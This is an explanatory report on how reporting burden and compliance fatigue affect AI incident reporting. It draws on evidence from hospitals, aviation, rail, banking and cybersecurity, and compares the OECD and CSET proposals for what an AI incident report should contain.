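# Reporting burden and compliance fatigue in AI incident reporting

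## What is reporting burden, and how could it make incident reports fewer or worse?

AI incident reporting means notifying an outside body, usually a government agency, when an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. Airlines, hospitals and banks have had reporting duties for decades, and governments have begun to extend them to AI companies. Reporting burden is the time, money and effort needed to learn the rule, decide whether an event falls under it, file the report and answer questions afterwards. Regulators worry about this burden partly because it is expensive and partly because they suspect that, past some point, it makes the reports worse. Compliance fatigue is the usual name for one way this happens, in which people take less care over reports as the demands pile up or repeat.

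The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by luck or because someone stopped it. A hazard is an unsafe condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a patient takes it and falls ill, that is an incident. If a pharmacist catches the mistake, it is a near miss. The chatbot's tendency to get doses wrong is a hazard, even if no one has asked it about a dose yet.

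### Who reports to whom, and why

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes three channels for reporting AI incidents. Under mandatory reporting, a regulation requires organisations to report certain events, usually to a government agency. Under voluntary reporting, individuals and groups are invited to report to an agency or a professional body, often under written guidelines. Citizen reporting is open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups. Much of the early record of AI harm came through the citizen channel. By September 2023, the volunteer-supported AI Incident Database held 2,813 press reports covering 547 separate incidents. The EU AI Act adds a mandatory channel for what it calls serious incidents.

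Incident reporting systems are set up to help others learn from failures and to hold firms to account. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries and concluded that systems rarely serve both purposes, because the two call for opposite designs. Engineers who expect a fine will not volunteer the details of a mistake, but a regulator that promises never to act on their reports cannot use them to penalise anyone. The purpose also affects how much work reporting takes. Learning benefits from long narratives and from reports of near misses, which are numerous, while a regulator seeking accountability can often rely on well-established facts about a few serious events.

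### What burden consists of, and how governments count it

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, scholars of public policy, divided administrative burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs in their book *Administrative Burden* (2018). They were writing about citizens who apply for benefits or try to vote, but the categories also fit companies fairly well. An AI developer's learning costs are the effort of finding out whether a law applies, which authority to notify and what "serious" means. Its compliance costs are the hours spent pulling logs, completing the form and having lawyers read it. Individuals bear the psychological costs, which are stress, loss of control and the discomfort of putting a colleague's error on record.

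The US government counts only part of this burden. The 1980 Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to estimate the "burden hours" before it puts the same questions to ten or more people. The basic calculation multiplies the number of respondents by the number of reports each will file in a year and the hours each report takes. If fifty developers each filed four reports a year, and each report took eight hours, the total would be 1,600 hours.

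That sum counts hours per report, but a company may do much of its work on events that never become reports. Suppose staff go through a thousand complaints and automated alerts to find three events that meet the legal test. An estimate based only on the time needed to fill in a form will miss the time spent on the other 997. The Act's definition of burden is broad enough to include searching through records, so an agency can add this screening time if it asks about it. The same problem arises in banking. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) reports that FinCEN puts the work of completing one report at between half an hour and three hours. But a bank also has to monitor all its transactions to find the few worth reporting.

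Survey researchers define burden more broadly than the burden-hours formula does. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1977 list of four factors: length, effort, frequency and stress. Burden hours capture length and some of the effort. They rise only in proportion to frequency, so the formula counts the fortieth report of the year the same as the first and leaves out any effect of fatigue.

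### Fewer reports, and thinner ones

Most simply, reporting burden can stop people from filing reports at all. Someone who notices a problem may decide not to report it because the form would take an hour and the benefit would go mostly to other people.

Survey researchers have studied a similar choice. For *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) told people invited to a web survey that it would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hanson and colleagues report that 75% of those told 10 minutes started the survey, compared with 65% for 20 minutes and 62% for 30. Beebe et al. (2010) cite evidence from 56 trials of mailed questionnaires, in which the odds of a reply were about 60% higher for shorter forms.

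A lack of incident reports is harder to interpret. Of 1,551 operating-room nurses in China who had seen at least one near miss in the previous year, 69% had formally reported none, according to *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*. Extra work is one possible reason, but Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, also list fear of reprisals, scepticism and lack of trust. Any of these could explain a low count, and a shorter form would address only the extra work.

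Burden can also make reports less informative without reducing their number. Galesic and Bosnjak tested for this too. They grouped the questions into blocks by theme and put the blocks in random order, so the same question came early for some respondents and late for others. This let them separate the effect of a question's position from the effect of the question itself. Answers to later questions were faster, shorter and more uniform. In an incident report, the equivalent would be a two-line account of the cause and the same box ticked for every item.

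A later experiment found a much smaller effect. Hanson and colleagues randomly assigned 4,000 Austrian households to either a 182-question survey announced as taking 35 minutes or a 274-question survey announced as taking 50. The shorter version drew a 38% response and the longer one 34%. On the questions common to both, the researchers found no significant difference in quality, with respondents skipping an average of 3.2 items in the short version and 3.4 in the long one. Both versions were long and came with cash and vouchers, so the result does not contradict the 2009 study. It suggests that cutting an already long form by a third may do little to improve response rates or answer quality.

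These findings may only partly apply to incident reports. The people in the experiments were volunteers who had nothing at stake and could close the browser. A compliance officer is at work, may face a penalty for leaving a field blank, and has lawyers reading the draft. Those pressures should make outright refusal rarer than in a survey, but they do less to prevent short, vague free-text accounts of what went wrong, since those still count as answers. The experiments also measured tiredness within a single questionnaire, so they cannot show the compliance fatigue that builds up over months of similar reports.

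A form can also make reports late if it requires a finding on causes, because the company then has a reason to wait until its investigation is over. By then the authority has lost the chance to warn anyone else. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for severe AI incidents, in which the company sends a short first notice soon after discovery and completes it as it establishes the facts. The company would still have to do most of the same work, but could do some of it later.

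### Defensive reporting and the "crying wolf" model

Penalties for failing to report can also lead to too many reports. In defensive reporting, people file reports of little value to avoid punishment, and Takáts built a formal model of how this can leave an authority knowing less.

The model has a bank, a government and one money transfer, which may or may not be laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is suspicious. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs something. The government sees only whether a report arrived, and chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

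For example, suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, 100 of which are laundering, and its signal is right nine times in ten. The signal flags 180 transfers, of which 90 are laundering and 90 are innocent. If the bank reports those 180, the authority knows where to look, because half of the reported transfers are laundering, compared with about 1.2% of the unreported ones (10 of 820).

Reporting one of those 820 unsuspicious transfers costs the bank, say, $100 in staff time. Not reporting it costs the bank the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the 1.2% chance that the transfer is laundering and by the chance, say 10%, that the government would uncover it without a report. These are equal when the fine is $82,000. More generally, the bank reports even unsuspicious transfers once F > c/(β₀I₀), where F is the fine, c the cost of a report, β₀ the chance that an unsuspicious transfer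 is laundering and I₀ the chance of discovery. Above that threshold it reports all 1,000 transfers, and one report in ten points to a crime, the same rate the authority would have found by picking transfers at random. In the model, prosecutions fall back to the level they would have had with no fines, and society also pays for the monitoring and paperwork.

It follows that fines should be high enough to make the bank monitor but no higher, and that it can make sense to charge banks a fee for each report. The burden is useful here because the cost of filing stops the bank from reporting everything. Halving that cost to $50 would lower the fine that triggers blanket reporting to $41,000.

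Takáts compared the model with US data. FinCEN's fines for neglected reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These national trends fit the model, but they span the attacks of September 2001, when much else about law enforcement changed.

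Better data from Italy are mixed. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013 and compared inspected banks with similar uninspected ones. Inspection raised the number of reports by about 18%, chiefly where the supervisor took some action afterwards. High-risk reports rose along with low-risk ones, so there was no sign that the extra reports diluted the information. Using data from 2009 to 2012, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, concluded that Italian bankers probably do over-report. False alarms likely rose after Italy told banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk, while missed cases fell. This study used a theoretical model to infer errors that were not directly observed, so the first study deserves more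 weight on whether the reports got worse. However, the inspections in the first study often ended in something milder than a heavy fine, and Takáts's model also predicts that moderate pressure helps. Taken together, the evidence suggests that severe penalties risk making reports less informative through over-reporting, but that enforcement does not necessarily have this effect.

Another reason for caution in applying the model to AI is that banks report on their customers, while an AI developer that reports an incident usually reports on itself. Takáts recommends modest fines because the bank is an honest informant and not the criminal. A developer may invite a lawsuit by reporting, which gives it a motive to stay silent that the bank in the model lacks. Defensive reporting seems most likely for events that cause little embarrassment, such as minor near misses, when the rule is vague and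 the penalty is large.

### When more arrives than anyone can read

Overload can occur even if every report is honest and careful. The World Health Organization's guidelines, quoted in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, warn that a request for all errors may bring in an overwhelming number of reports. Wei and Heim make the same point about the reporting threshold, the rule for which events people must report. If it is too low, reports of doubtful use inundate the system. Overload can then discourage people from reporting. Barach and Small found that rapid, meaningful feedback helps a reporting system succeed, and an office with a backlog cannot give it.

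Including near misses could greatly increase the number of reports. Barach and Small put near misses at 3 to 300 times as frequent as harmful events in medicine. Wald and Shojania, in *Incident Reporting*, a chapter for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, repeat the range, citing Barach and Small among others, and Wei and Heim take their "up to 300" from the same agency's report, so these are not three separate measurements. An older ratio, 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries and one major one, comes from the industrial safety writer Herbert Heinrich. People call it a law, but *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of Indian guidelines for intensive care, points out that it was only an estimate. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites a much higher figure, about 7,700 near misses for each serious medical accident.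 Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and it will depend heavily on what counts as a near miss.

In this invented example, which uses 300 as an upper estimate, a company has ten AI incidents in a year, each report takes eight hours, and the office that receives the reports can read 500.

| Rule | Reports | Hours to file | What the office reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents only | 10 | 80 | All of them |
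| Near misses too, on the same form | 3,010 | 24,080 | About one in six |
| Near misses on a two-minute form | 3,010 | 180 | About one in six |
| Two-minute form, sorted by severity | 3,010 | 180 | All 10 incidents and 490 near misses |

If the office picks reports at random under the second rule, it will read, on average, one or two of the ten about actual harm. Under the first rule, it got all ten. The two-minute form cuts filing time by more than 99%, but helps the office only by making each near miss quicker to read. Sorting by severity lets the office read the reports of actual harm first, but saves the company no time. The result also depends on the number of near misses per incident. With three, there would be 40 reports and the office could read them all; it runs out of capacity once the number passes 49.

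Both remedies have problems that the table doesn't show. To sort reports, someone has to judge their severity, and if the company does this, the office has to trust its judgement. In the Italian data, banks marked an average of 12.9 reports a quarter as high-risk, while the authority gave that rating to about 10. An AI company describing its own failures might well understate their severity instead.

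The 180 hours are official burden hours, which don't include time spent screening events. Suppose that for each reportable event, staff also examine nine that turn out not to qualify, at ten minutes each. That adds 4,515 hours, which a clearer threshold might reduce but a shorter form would not. In Takáts's model, making reports easier to file also strengthens the incentive to report everything, so a two-minute form backed by a large fine for omissions could bring in far more than 3,000 near misses. Most existing near-miss systems avoid this problem by being voluntary, since nobody needs to file defensively when omissions carry no penalty.

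## What do aviation, healthcare and other sectors show?

Most of the direct evidence on reporting burden comes from hospitals, where researchers have spent decades asking doctors and nurses why they do not report incidents. Aviation, railways, road transport and cybersecurity show how different protections, penalties and deadlines affect reporting.

### Why hospital staff do not report

*Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six South Australian hospitals between 2001 and 2003. The questionnaire listed 19 possible reasons for not reporting. Lack of feedback was the most common, with 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses agreeing that they never heard what action followed. Fewer, 54% of doctors and 44% of nurses, agreed that the form took too long and that they didn't have the time. Far fewer worried about litigation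 or disciplinary action.

The question about time combined two complaints, a long form and a busy ward, and a shorter form would fix only the first. In answer to a separate question, only about a third of respondents agreed that the form was too complicated and required too much detail. Fear may have been low at these hospitals because reporters had statutory immunity under the system they used.

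Other surveys rank the reasons for not reporting differently. *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting* (Kurihara, Watari and colleagues, 2022) covers responses from 5,810 doctors in their first two years of practice. They complained most often about time, and few mentioned feedback or punishment. Among the 211 cancer-care staff in *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, fear of legal action came well ahead of both time and feedback.

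| Respondents | Takes too long | No feedback | Fear of discipline or punishment | Fear of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, Evans and colleagues | 54% | 58% | 8% | 21% |
| Nurses, Evans and colleagues | 44% | 62% | 18% | 21% |
| Junior doctors, Kurihara and colleagues | 45% | 10% | 6% | Not asked |
| Cancer-care staff, *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* | 34% | 34% | 49% | 59% |

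The questionnaires used different wording and different lists of reasons, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, between a third and just over half of each group complained about time, but the share who feared punishment ranged from 6% to 49%. Complaints about burden seem fairly constant, while fear depends much more on where people work.

However, complaints about time do not show that time stops people from reporting. In the Japanese survey, 52% of the doctors who had filed a report in the past year complained about the time it took, compared with 39% of those who had filed none. If time were the main obstacle, the doctors who had filed none should have complained more. They were more likely not to know which events to report (39% against 25%) or how to report them (29% against 6%). Some of this gap is unsurprising, because 1,244 of the 3,086 doctors who had filed nothing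 said they had seen no incidents, and so had no reason to learn the procedure.

These are learning costs, and they occur elsewhere too. Only 43% of the Australian doctors knew where to find the form. *Beyond the report*, an interview study of maternity services, found that staff reported some events twice and others not at all because they were unsure what to report and who should report it. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a review of 44 studies, found that gaps in knowledge and training were the main barrier.

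Burden has a smaller role in the largest review. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) collected 748 mentions of barriers to reporting from 110 studies. Fear of adverse consequences accounted for 161, or 22%. The time a report takes accounted for 29 and the complexity of the process for 28, together 8%. But the review counted every mention of a barrier, including repeats within a study, rather than the number of people who reported it. A questionnaire with five questions about fear and one about the reporting form would therefore add more to the total for fear, whatever the staff answered.

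### What happened when hospitals shortened the form

*Speak Up For Safety* (Kanaley, Sosa and Brown, 2022) describes a trial at a children's hospital in Rochester, New York. Staff could choose a short form with seven required fields instead of the usual 16. Over 24 months, the median number of reports a month rose 17%, from 188 to 220. Use of the short form grew almost eightfold, so some of the short reports probably replaced long ones.

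The hospital had no comparison group, and it was also training staff in error prevention. The biggest increase came when that training began to cover the new form. The results also don't show whether the short reports were as useful for learning as the long ones.

South Australian hospitals ran a stronger test in 2003, comparing ten units that changed their reporting system with ten similar units. The ten units replaced a three-page form with a single page. They also received training, regular feedback and a telephone line on which a nurse would take down the report. Reports from inpatient wards rose by about 60 per 10,000 days of occupied beds relative to the comparison units. Reporting did not improve in intensive care units or among doctors on the wards. Because the hospitals made all the changes at once, the increase can't be attributed to the shorter form alone.

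Staff used the single page for 79% of reports and the telephone for the rest. Calls averaged more than nine minutes. Problems with documentation made up 13% of written reports and 5% of calls, while problems with human performance made up 2% of written reports and 7% of calls. People may find it easier to explain a colleague's mistake aloud than to fit it on a page, but staff chose which route to use, so they may have telephoned about different events.

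Other hospitals increased reporting in different ways. In *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, junior doctors took a safety course, and reports from junior doctors at their hospital rose from 19 to 44 over comparable eight-month periods. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* describes an emergency department that built its own reporting tool as part of a wider quality programme. Its doctors filed 81 reports in 2009 and 561 in 2012, even though the tool collected fuller information about each event.

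*Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*, a systematic review, found only four studies that met its standards. Two showed a significant increase in reporting after a new reporting system was introduced, two did not, and the reviewers drew no conclusion for practice. A shorter form probably increases reporting somewhat, but nobody has measured its effect separately from the training and feedback that usually accompany it.

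### Too many reports and too little investigation

Carl Macrae, a psychologist who studies safety, argues in *The problem with incident reporting* (2015) that hospitals should worry less about the number of reports. "We collect too much and do too little," he writes. He thinks healthcare copied aviation's reporting forms and databases without copying its investigations. In an airline, a report is brief and often inaccurate, and it prompts someone to find out what happened. Hospitals tend to treat the reports themselves as the data, so they keep asking for more of them, with more detail in each.

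Macrae's main example is the national reporting system of Britain's National Health Service, which had received 1.7 million reports. About a fifth, or roughly 340,000, were about patients falling, and many added little new information. Macrae suggests counting common falls in some other way and keeping incident reports for serious, unusual or surprising events. On this view, a hospital that receives the same report again and again is reporting incidents well but learning little from them.

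This argument changes what a form needs to include. If a patient receives someone else's medicine, that fact alone justifies an investigation. Asking the nurse for a full account of the causes takes time and discourages reporting, and the answers are often wrong because nobody has investigated yet. But if an authority shortens its form without hiring people to investigate afterwards, it will know less about each event.

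Macrae's article does not test its argument, since it doesn't compare hospitals that cut back their reporting with hospitals that didn't. Macrae had also advised the parliamentary inquiry that recommended a national body to investigate patient safety incidents, and so was already committed to the article's call for more investigation. Macrae accepts that reporting systems detect only a tiny fraction of the events that harm patients, so a hospital can have too many reports overall, including hundreds about falls, and still have none about a dangerous drug error.

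### Aviation's reporting system and its railway copy

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the usual model for voluntary reporting. NASA has run it since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it, and it has received more than two million reports.

A pilot who has flown above an assigned altitude, for example, fills in a form about the flight and describes what happened. NASA's analysts read each report to look for hazards that need an urgent warning and to choose which reports to analyse in full. They remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database. The pilot gets back the part of the form with their name on it, stamped as proof of filing.

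If the FAA later finds that a pilot with that proof broke a rule, it will generally waive the penalty as long as the pilot reported within ten days and the breach was accidental and involved no crime or accident. Wei and Heim also credit the choice of NASA, which does not regulate airlines and so cannot impose penalties. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *About C3RS*, NASA has never violated a reporter's confidentiality.

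ASRS received its two million reports despite using a detailed form. The form asks about the pilot's experience, the weather, the aircraft and the airspace, and it also asks for a written account. Pilots put up with this because the report may protect their licence, so some of them probably file mainly for protection, which is a mild form of defensive reporting.

The railway version has been much less successful. The Federal Railroad Administration began piloting the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2007, again with NASA handling the reports. In *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 23 members among nearly 800 US railroads. These members were about 3% of railroads but employed about 23% of eligible workers. FreightWaves lists nine passenger railroads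 among the members, and all but one of the others were in the smallest class of freight railroad.

The largest freight railroads all agreed to join a voluntary safety program after a train carrying chemicals derailed and burned in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. By September 2025 none had fully joined, and only BNSF and Norfolk Southern had started trials (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). A federal working group on participation had also recently disbanded (*Freight Railroads Don’t Join Voluntary Safety Program, Report Finds*).

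The two million ASRS reports and the 23 railroads in C3RS aren't directly comparable, because they result from different decisions. A pilot can report to ASRS regardless of the airline's view, because the regulator provides the protection. C3RS protects workers from discipline by their employer, so they can use it only if the employer has joined. The number of member railroads therefore reflects what railroad managers think of the scheme and is little evidence of whether train crews mind filling in a form.

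The burden of taking part may explain some of the managers' reluctance. A member railroad has to reach an agreement with the regulator and the unions, and help staff a team that reviews reports and decides what to fix. GAO interviewed 14 railroads outside the scheme, including all the largest freight companies. Their reasons for not joining were that they already had similar internal systems and were concerned about confidentiality. The point about internal systems is partly a complaint about duplicated work. But joining also means giving up some power to punish employees, and a company may be less willing to mention that to an auditor.

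Railroads that stay out of C3RS, a voluntary safety scheme, may be missing a benefit. PropertyCasualty360 cites studies in which accidents among participants fell by roughly 20%. Companies that volunteer may be improving in other ways too, so C3RS may not explain the whole drop.

### What happens when reporting becomes compulsory

Dixon and Frase offer two comparisons in which compulsory reporting seems to help a great deal. This suggests that burden may not be the main thing keeping reports away, since a legal duty does not reduce the work of reporting.

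New York State's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, hospitals in the state sent 176 reports to a voluntary national scheme run by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. The mandatory system collected about 63 times as many. But the Joint Commission asked only for "sentinel events", meaning death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, while New York also collected less serious complications, so New York would have received more reports even if every hospital had followed both sets of rules perfectly.

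New York used its reports of surgery on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body to develop new protocols, which it issued in 2001. Recorded cases fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers this small, the fall could be due to chance, or hospitals could have reported a smaller share of their cases. Macrae raises the latter problem with any attempt to measure safety by counting reports.

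The second comparison is with cars that partly or fully drive themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes, and it recorded 522 between July 2021 and May 2023. Dixon and Frase think the order probably contributed to the increase, which is reasonable because companies had no such duty before.

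The size of the increase is much less certain. The 42 crashes are those NHTSA chose to investigate, while the 522 are those companies reported, most of which NHTSA would never have investigated in detail. The later figure also covers more kinds of automated driving, and more of these vehicles were on the road by then. A fair test would compare the crashes NHTSA knew about before and after the order, for the same kinds of vehicle and per mile driven.

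NHTSA reduced the order's demands in 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one. They no longer have to report minor crashes of self-driving vehicles that cause less than $1,000 of property damage. They also no longer have to report a crash of a car with driver assistance just because the car was towed away. The Department of Transportation said the change, part of a plan to speed up the development of automated vehicles, would remove unnecessary and repetitive paperwork while keeping the reports that matter most for safety.

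The longer deadline gives companies four extra days to check their facts, and the agency still gets the report. The higher thresholds, however, remove some crashes from the record altogether. They also make it harder to tell how the amendment affected compliance, because the number of reports would fall after the changes took effect in June 2025 even if companies reported as carefully as before. To separate a change in compliance from the effect of the new thresholds, researchers would have to recount the older crashes under them.

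### Many regulators asking about one incident

Burden can also come from the number of authorities that require a report. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread across 22 agencies. Each may be reasonable by itself, but they become a burden when several apply to one company during the same attack.

Suppose a bank pays a ransom to hackers who have locked its computers. Dixon and Frase list several deadlines that could apply. Banking regulators want notice within 36 hours. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires separate reports to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), within 72 hours for a substantial incident and within 24 hours for a ransom payment. If the bank has publicly traded shares, it may also have to disclose the attack under Securities and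 Exchange Commission rules. The staff working out which definition applies to which report may be the same people trying to restore the computers.

The rules for federal agencies deal with part of this problem through a form of phased reporting. They require notice within an hour, but they moved the analysis of causes to the end of the process so that agencies could report sooner. They don't remove the need to report to several authorities.

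CIRCIA's duties do not apply until CISA issues a final rule. In its 2024 proposal, CISA estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years, including $1.4 billion for industry. It expected the rule to cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports over that period, so many organisations would never file one. They would still have to find out whether the rule applied to them, and CISA expected industry to spend more on learning the rule than on reporting. Industry's share averages about $400 per organisation a year, but a company in the middle of an attack would pay far more than one that only had to read the rule.

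The Act allows a company to skip the CISA report if it has already given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe. This exception applies only if CISA and that agency have an agreement to share reports, so how much duplicate reporting it prevents depends on how many agreements CISA can reach. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule and set a new target of May 2026, saying it needed time to reduce the burden and bring the rule into line with other agencies' requirements.

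## How much do the OECD and CSET proposals ask reporters to provide?

The OECD and CSET have each proposed a list of what an AI incident report should contain. The OECD requires the same seven answers from every reporter, whether a company or a member of the public. CSET would ask the public for a few details and companies for many more.

### How the OECD cut 88 questions to seven

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form with 29 criteria, or separate pieces of information that it asks for. The team started with 88 criteria from four existing lists: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, an OECD portal for product recalls, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects news stories about AI harm. It kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the lists, then added 19 that it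 considered essential and that the first ten did not cover.

The form cuts technical questions the most. It keeps only four of the 25 criteria about the system's data and model, but nine of the 14 for basic facts such as the title and date. That makes sense for a form anyone can use, since few outsiders know how a company trained its model. But counting how often a question appears on other lists doesn't show how long it takes to answer, or whether anyone uses the answer.

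Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. Perset and colleagues explain that making only some criteria mandatory "streamlines the reporting process", while the optional ones let reporters add more if they have it.

The optional criteria include the system's name and version, the organisation behind it, the date and the country. Suppose ten people report that the same pharmacy chatbot gave them a dangerous dose. All ten reports could be valid without naming the chatbot, and the office could connect them only if the name appeared in a description or a screenshot. Staff would have to read every report to look for it, so the office would take on some of the work that reporters were spared.

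A form that required these facts from everyone would lose some reports, because a patient may not know which company made the model behind a pharmacy's chatbot. For a company reporting on its own product, the name, version and date are among the quickest questions to answer.

Some mandatory questions are harder to answer than others. Reporters must say whether the system directly caused the incident or contributed to it, or whether human error played a part, and a company may need to investigate to find out. They must also provide supporting material, which a user who has closed the chat may not have. The form also requires an email address and affiliation, which could deter an employee who fears reprisals.

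Reporters already state on the form how they are connected to the incident, so the form could require the name, version and date from developers and let everyone else answer "don't know". The framework allows this, because anyone who builds a reporting site around it can make more of the criteria mandatory. One public form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, used by the independent AIAAIC Repository, is already stricter in places. It requires the date, the place and the organisation that developed or used the system, but not the system's name.

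The OECD planned to test its form by letting people submit incidents directly to its monitor. In September 2025, its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still described this process as under development. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, an OECD conference talk from January 2026, described the monitor as tracking incidents in the mainstream media. News stories can show whether the categories fit the events, but not how long the form takes, which optional questions people skip or how many give up halfway, so the case for seven mandatory answers still rests on judgement.

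### What CSET would ask of companies and the public

In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) set out what CSET would include in a mandatory report. They argue that practical, adaptable classifications encourage more reporting than sophisticated ones. CSET's earlier scheme for classifying cases in the AI Incident Database had 70 criteria. The new list has nine headings covering about 24 questions, which is close to the OECD's 29 when counted the same way. However, CSET wants companies that are required to report to complete the whole list.

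Several of these questions take substantial work to answer. Seven concern severity, including how many people the incident affected, how long the harm lasted and whether the company can put it right. Another concerns the ethical impact, which CSET suggests assessing with either a UNESCO tool or the OECD's AI principles. Dixon and Frase accept that some facts will emerge only after investigation, and want an independent agency to do part of the investigating. They treat the company's response and the ethical impact as post-incident data but don't specify which other answers can wait.

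Each mandatory report would also include three technical documents. A system card describes the whole AI system, including its data, models and code. A model card covers the model's intended use and the data used to train and test it. A datasheet explains where the training data came from, what it contains and how its makers collected it. News reports rarely include such details, and without them an investigator may struggle to find the cause of an incident.

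A company could write these documents once and reuse them, so attaching them to every report would be less work than it seems. Dixon and Frase compare them to the nutrition labels on food. If a regulator kept the cards on file, each report would need only the system's name and version, which the OECD form leaves optional. Secrecy may be the larger obstacle. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to share data about their models and training, and being able to reuse a document doesn't make a company more willing to disclose it. A pharmacy that licenses its chatbot from another firm might not have the documents.

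The public would get a much shorter form covering basics such as what happened, which AI system was involved and the circumstances. Citizen reporting is part of the mix that CSET proposed in 2024, alongside mandatory and voluntary reporting. In that earlier brief, Dixon and Frase wanted lawmakers to define which incidents companies must report by the type and scale of harm and the kind of company, to keep the duty proportionate. Voluntary reports would cover events outside the legal definition, with lighter obligations. Dixon and Frase thought this option might also reduce resistance to mandatory reporting.

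A short form will not help if people don't think of sending it to the government. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had reported problems with products had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer, and only 10% a public authority. If people report problems with chatbots the same way, companies will receive most of the complaints, and the citizen channel will depend partly on what companies pass on.

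The 2024 brief also suggests that AI systems record some information automatically, as flight recorders do on aircraft. A system could save a snapshot of its technical state and surroundings when something goes wrong. For a chatbot, that might include the conversation, the time and the model version, so nobody would have to reconstruct them later. A person would still have to decide whether the event was reportable and find out what happened to the user. Dixon and Frase warn that recording raises concerns about security and proprietary data, and they see it as a supplement to reports.

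### Why near misses are compulsory and hazards are not

The OECD counts near misses as hazards, but CSET puts them in a separate category. Dixon and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car happens to be at the junction. They would make companies report this because it differs from a crash only in its outcome. Near misses can reveal new dangers early and show what prevented the harm.

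CSET would leave hazard reporting voluntary. Its incident system would exclude broader issues and risks, such as the possibility that AI will make people's opinions more alike. Dixon and Frase warn that including them could "inundate the system with large volumes of reports".

They don't apply this warning to near misses, even though their paper says near misses often make up most reports in healthcare. The number of near misses might be manageable for self-driving cars, but it could be very large for chatbots. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million medical questions a year and one in 10,000 answers is dangerous. If one in 100 of those 1,000 dangerous answers harms someone, there are ten incidents and 990 near misses. At eight hours a report, the company would spend 8,000 hours reporting them all.

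The company would also struggle to tell them apart. Its logs might show all 1,000 answers, but not which users followed the advice, so it would often be unable to answer the first question on CSET's list, whether harm occurred or nearly occurred.

The rule would also make it voluntary to report the most useful fact, that the chatbot gets doses wrong about once in 10,000 answers, because that is a hazard. Each wrong answer, however, would require its own report. Near misses alone could swamp the system if companies had to report them one at a time. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by accepting one report for all the near misses that share a cause. CSET's definition of a near miss includes a "series of events", which leaves room for such a report. The company could describe the pattern once and attach a few cases in which someone caught the mistake, which would preserve most of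 what can be learned from near misses.

### One chatbot incident on both forms

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a patient to take a double dose of a blood thinner. The patient takes it, starts bleeding and spends two nights in hospital. The pharmacy licensed the chatbot from a software company, which built it on a third firm's model. The table compares what the OECD form asks of any reporter with what CSET would ask of a company and of the public.

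| Information | OECD form | CSET, company | CSET, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot recommended a double dose | Required | Required | Included |
| The harm was physical | Required | Required | Only if described |
| Screenshot of the conversation | Required, or other supporting material | Not listed | Not listed |
| Name of the chatbot | Optional | Required | Included |
| Companies that built and ran it | Optional | Required | Not listed |
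| Date and place | Optional | Required | Included as circumstances |
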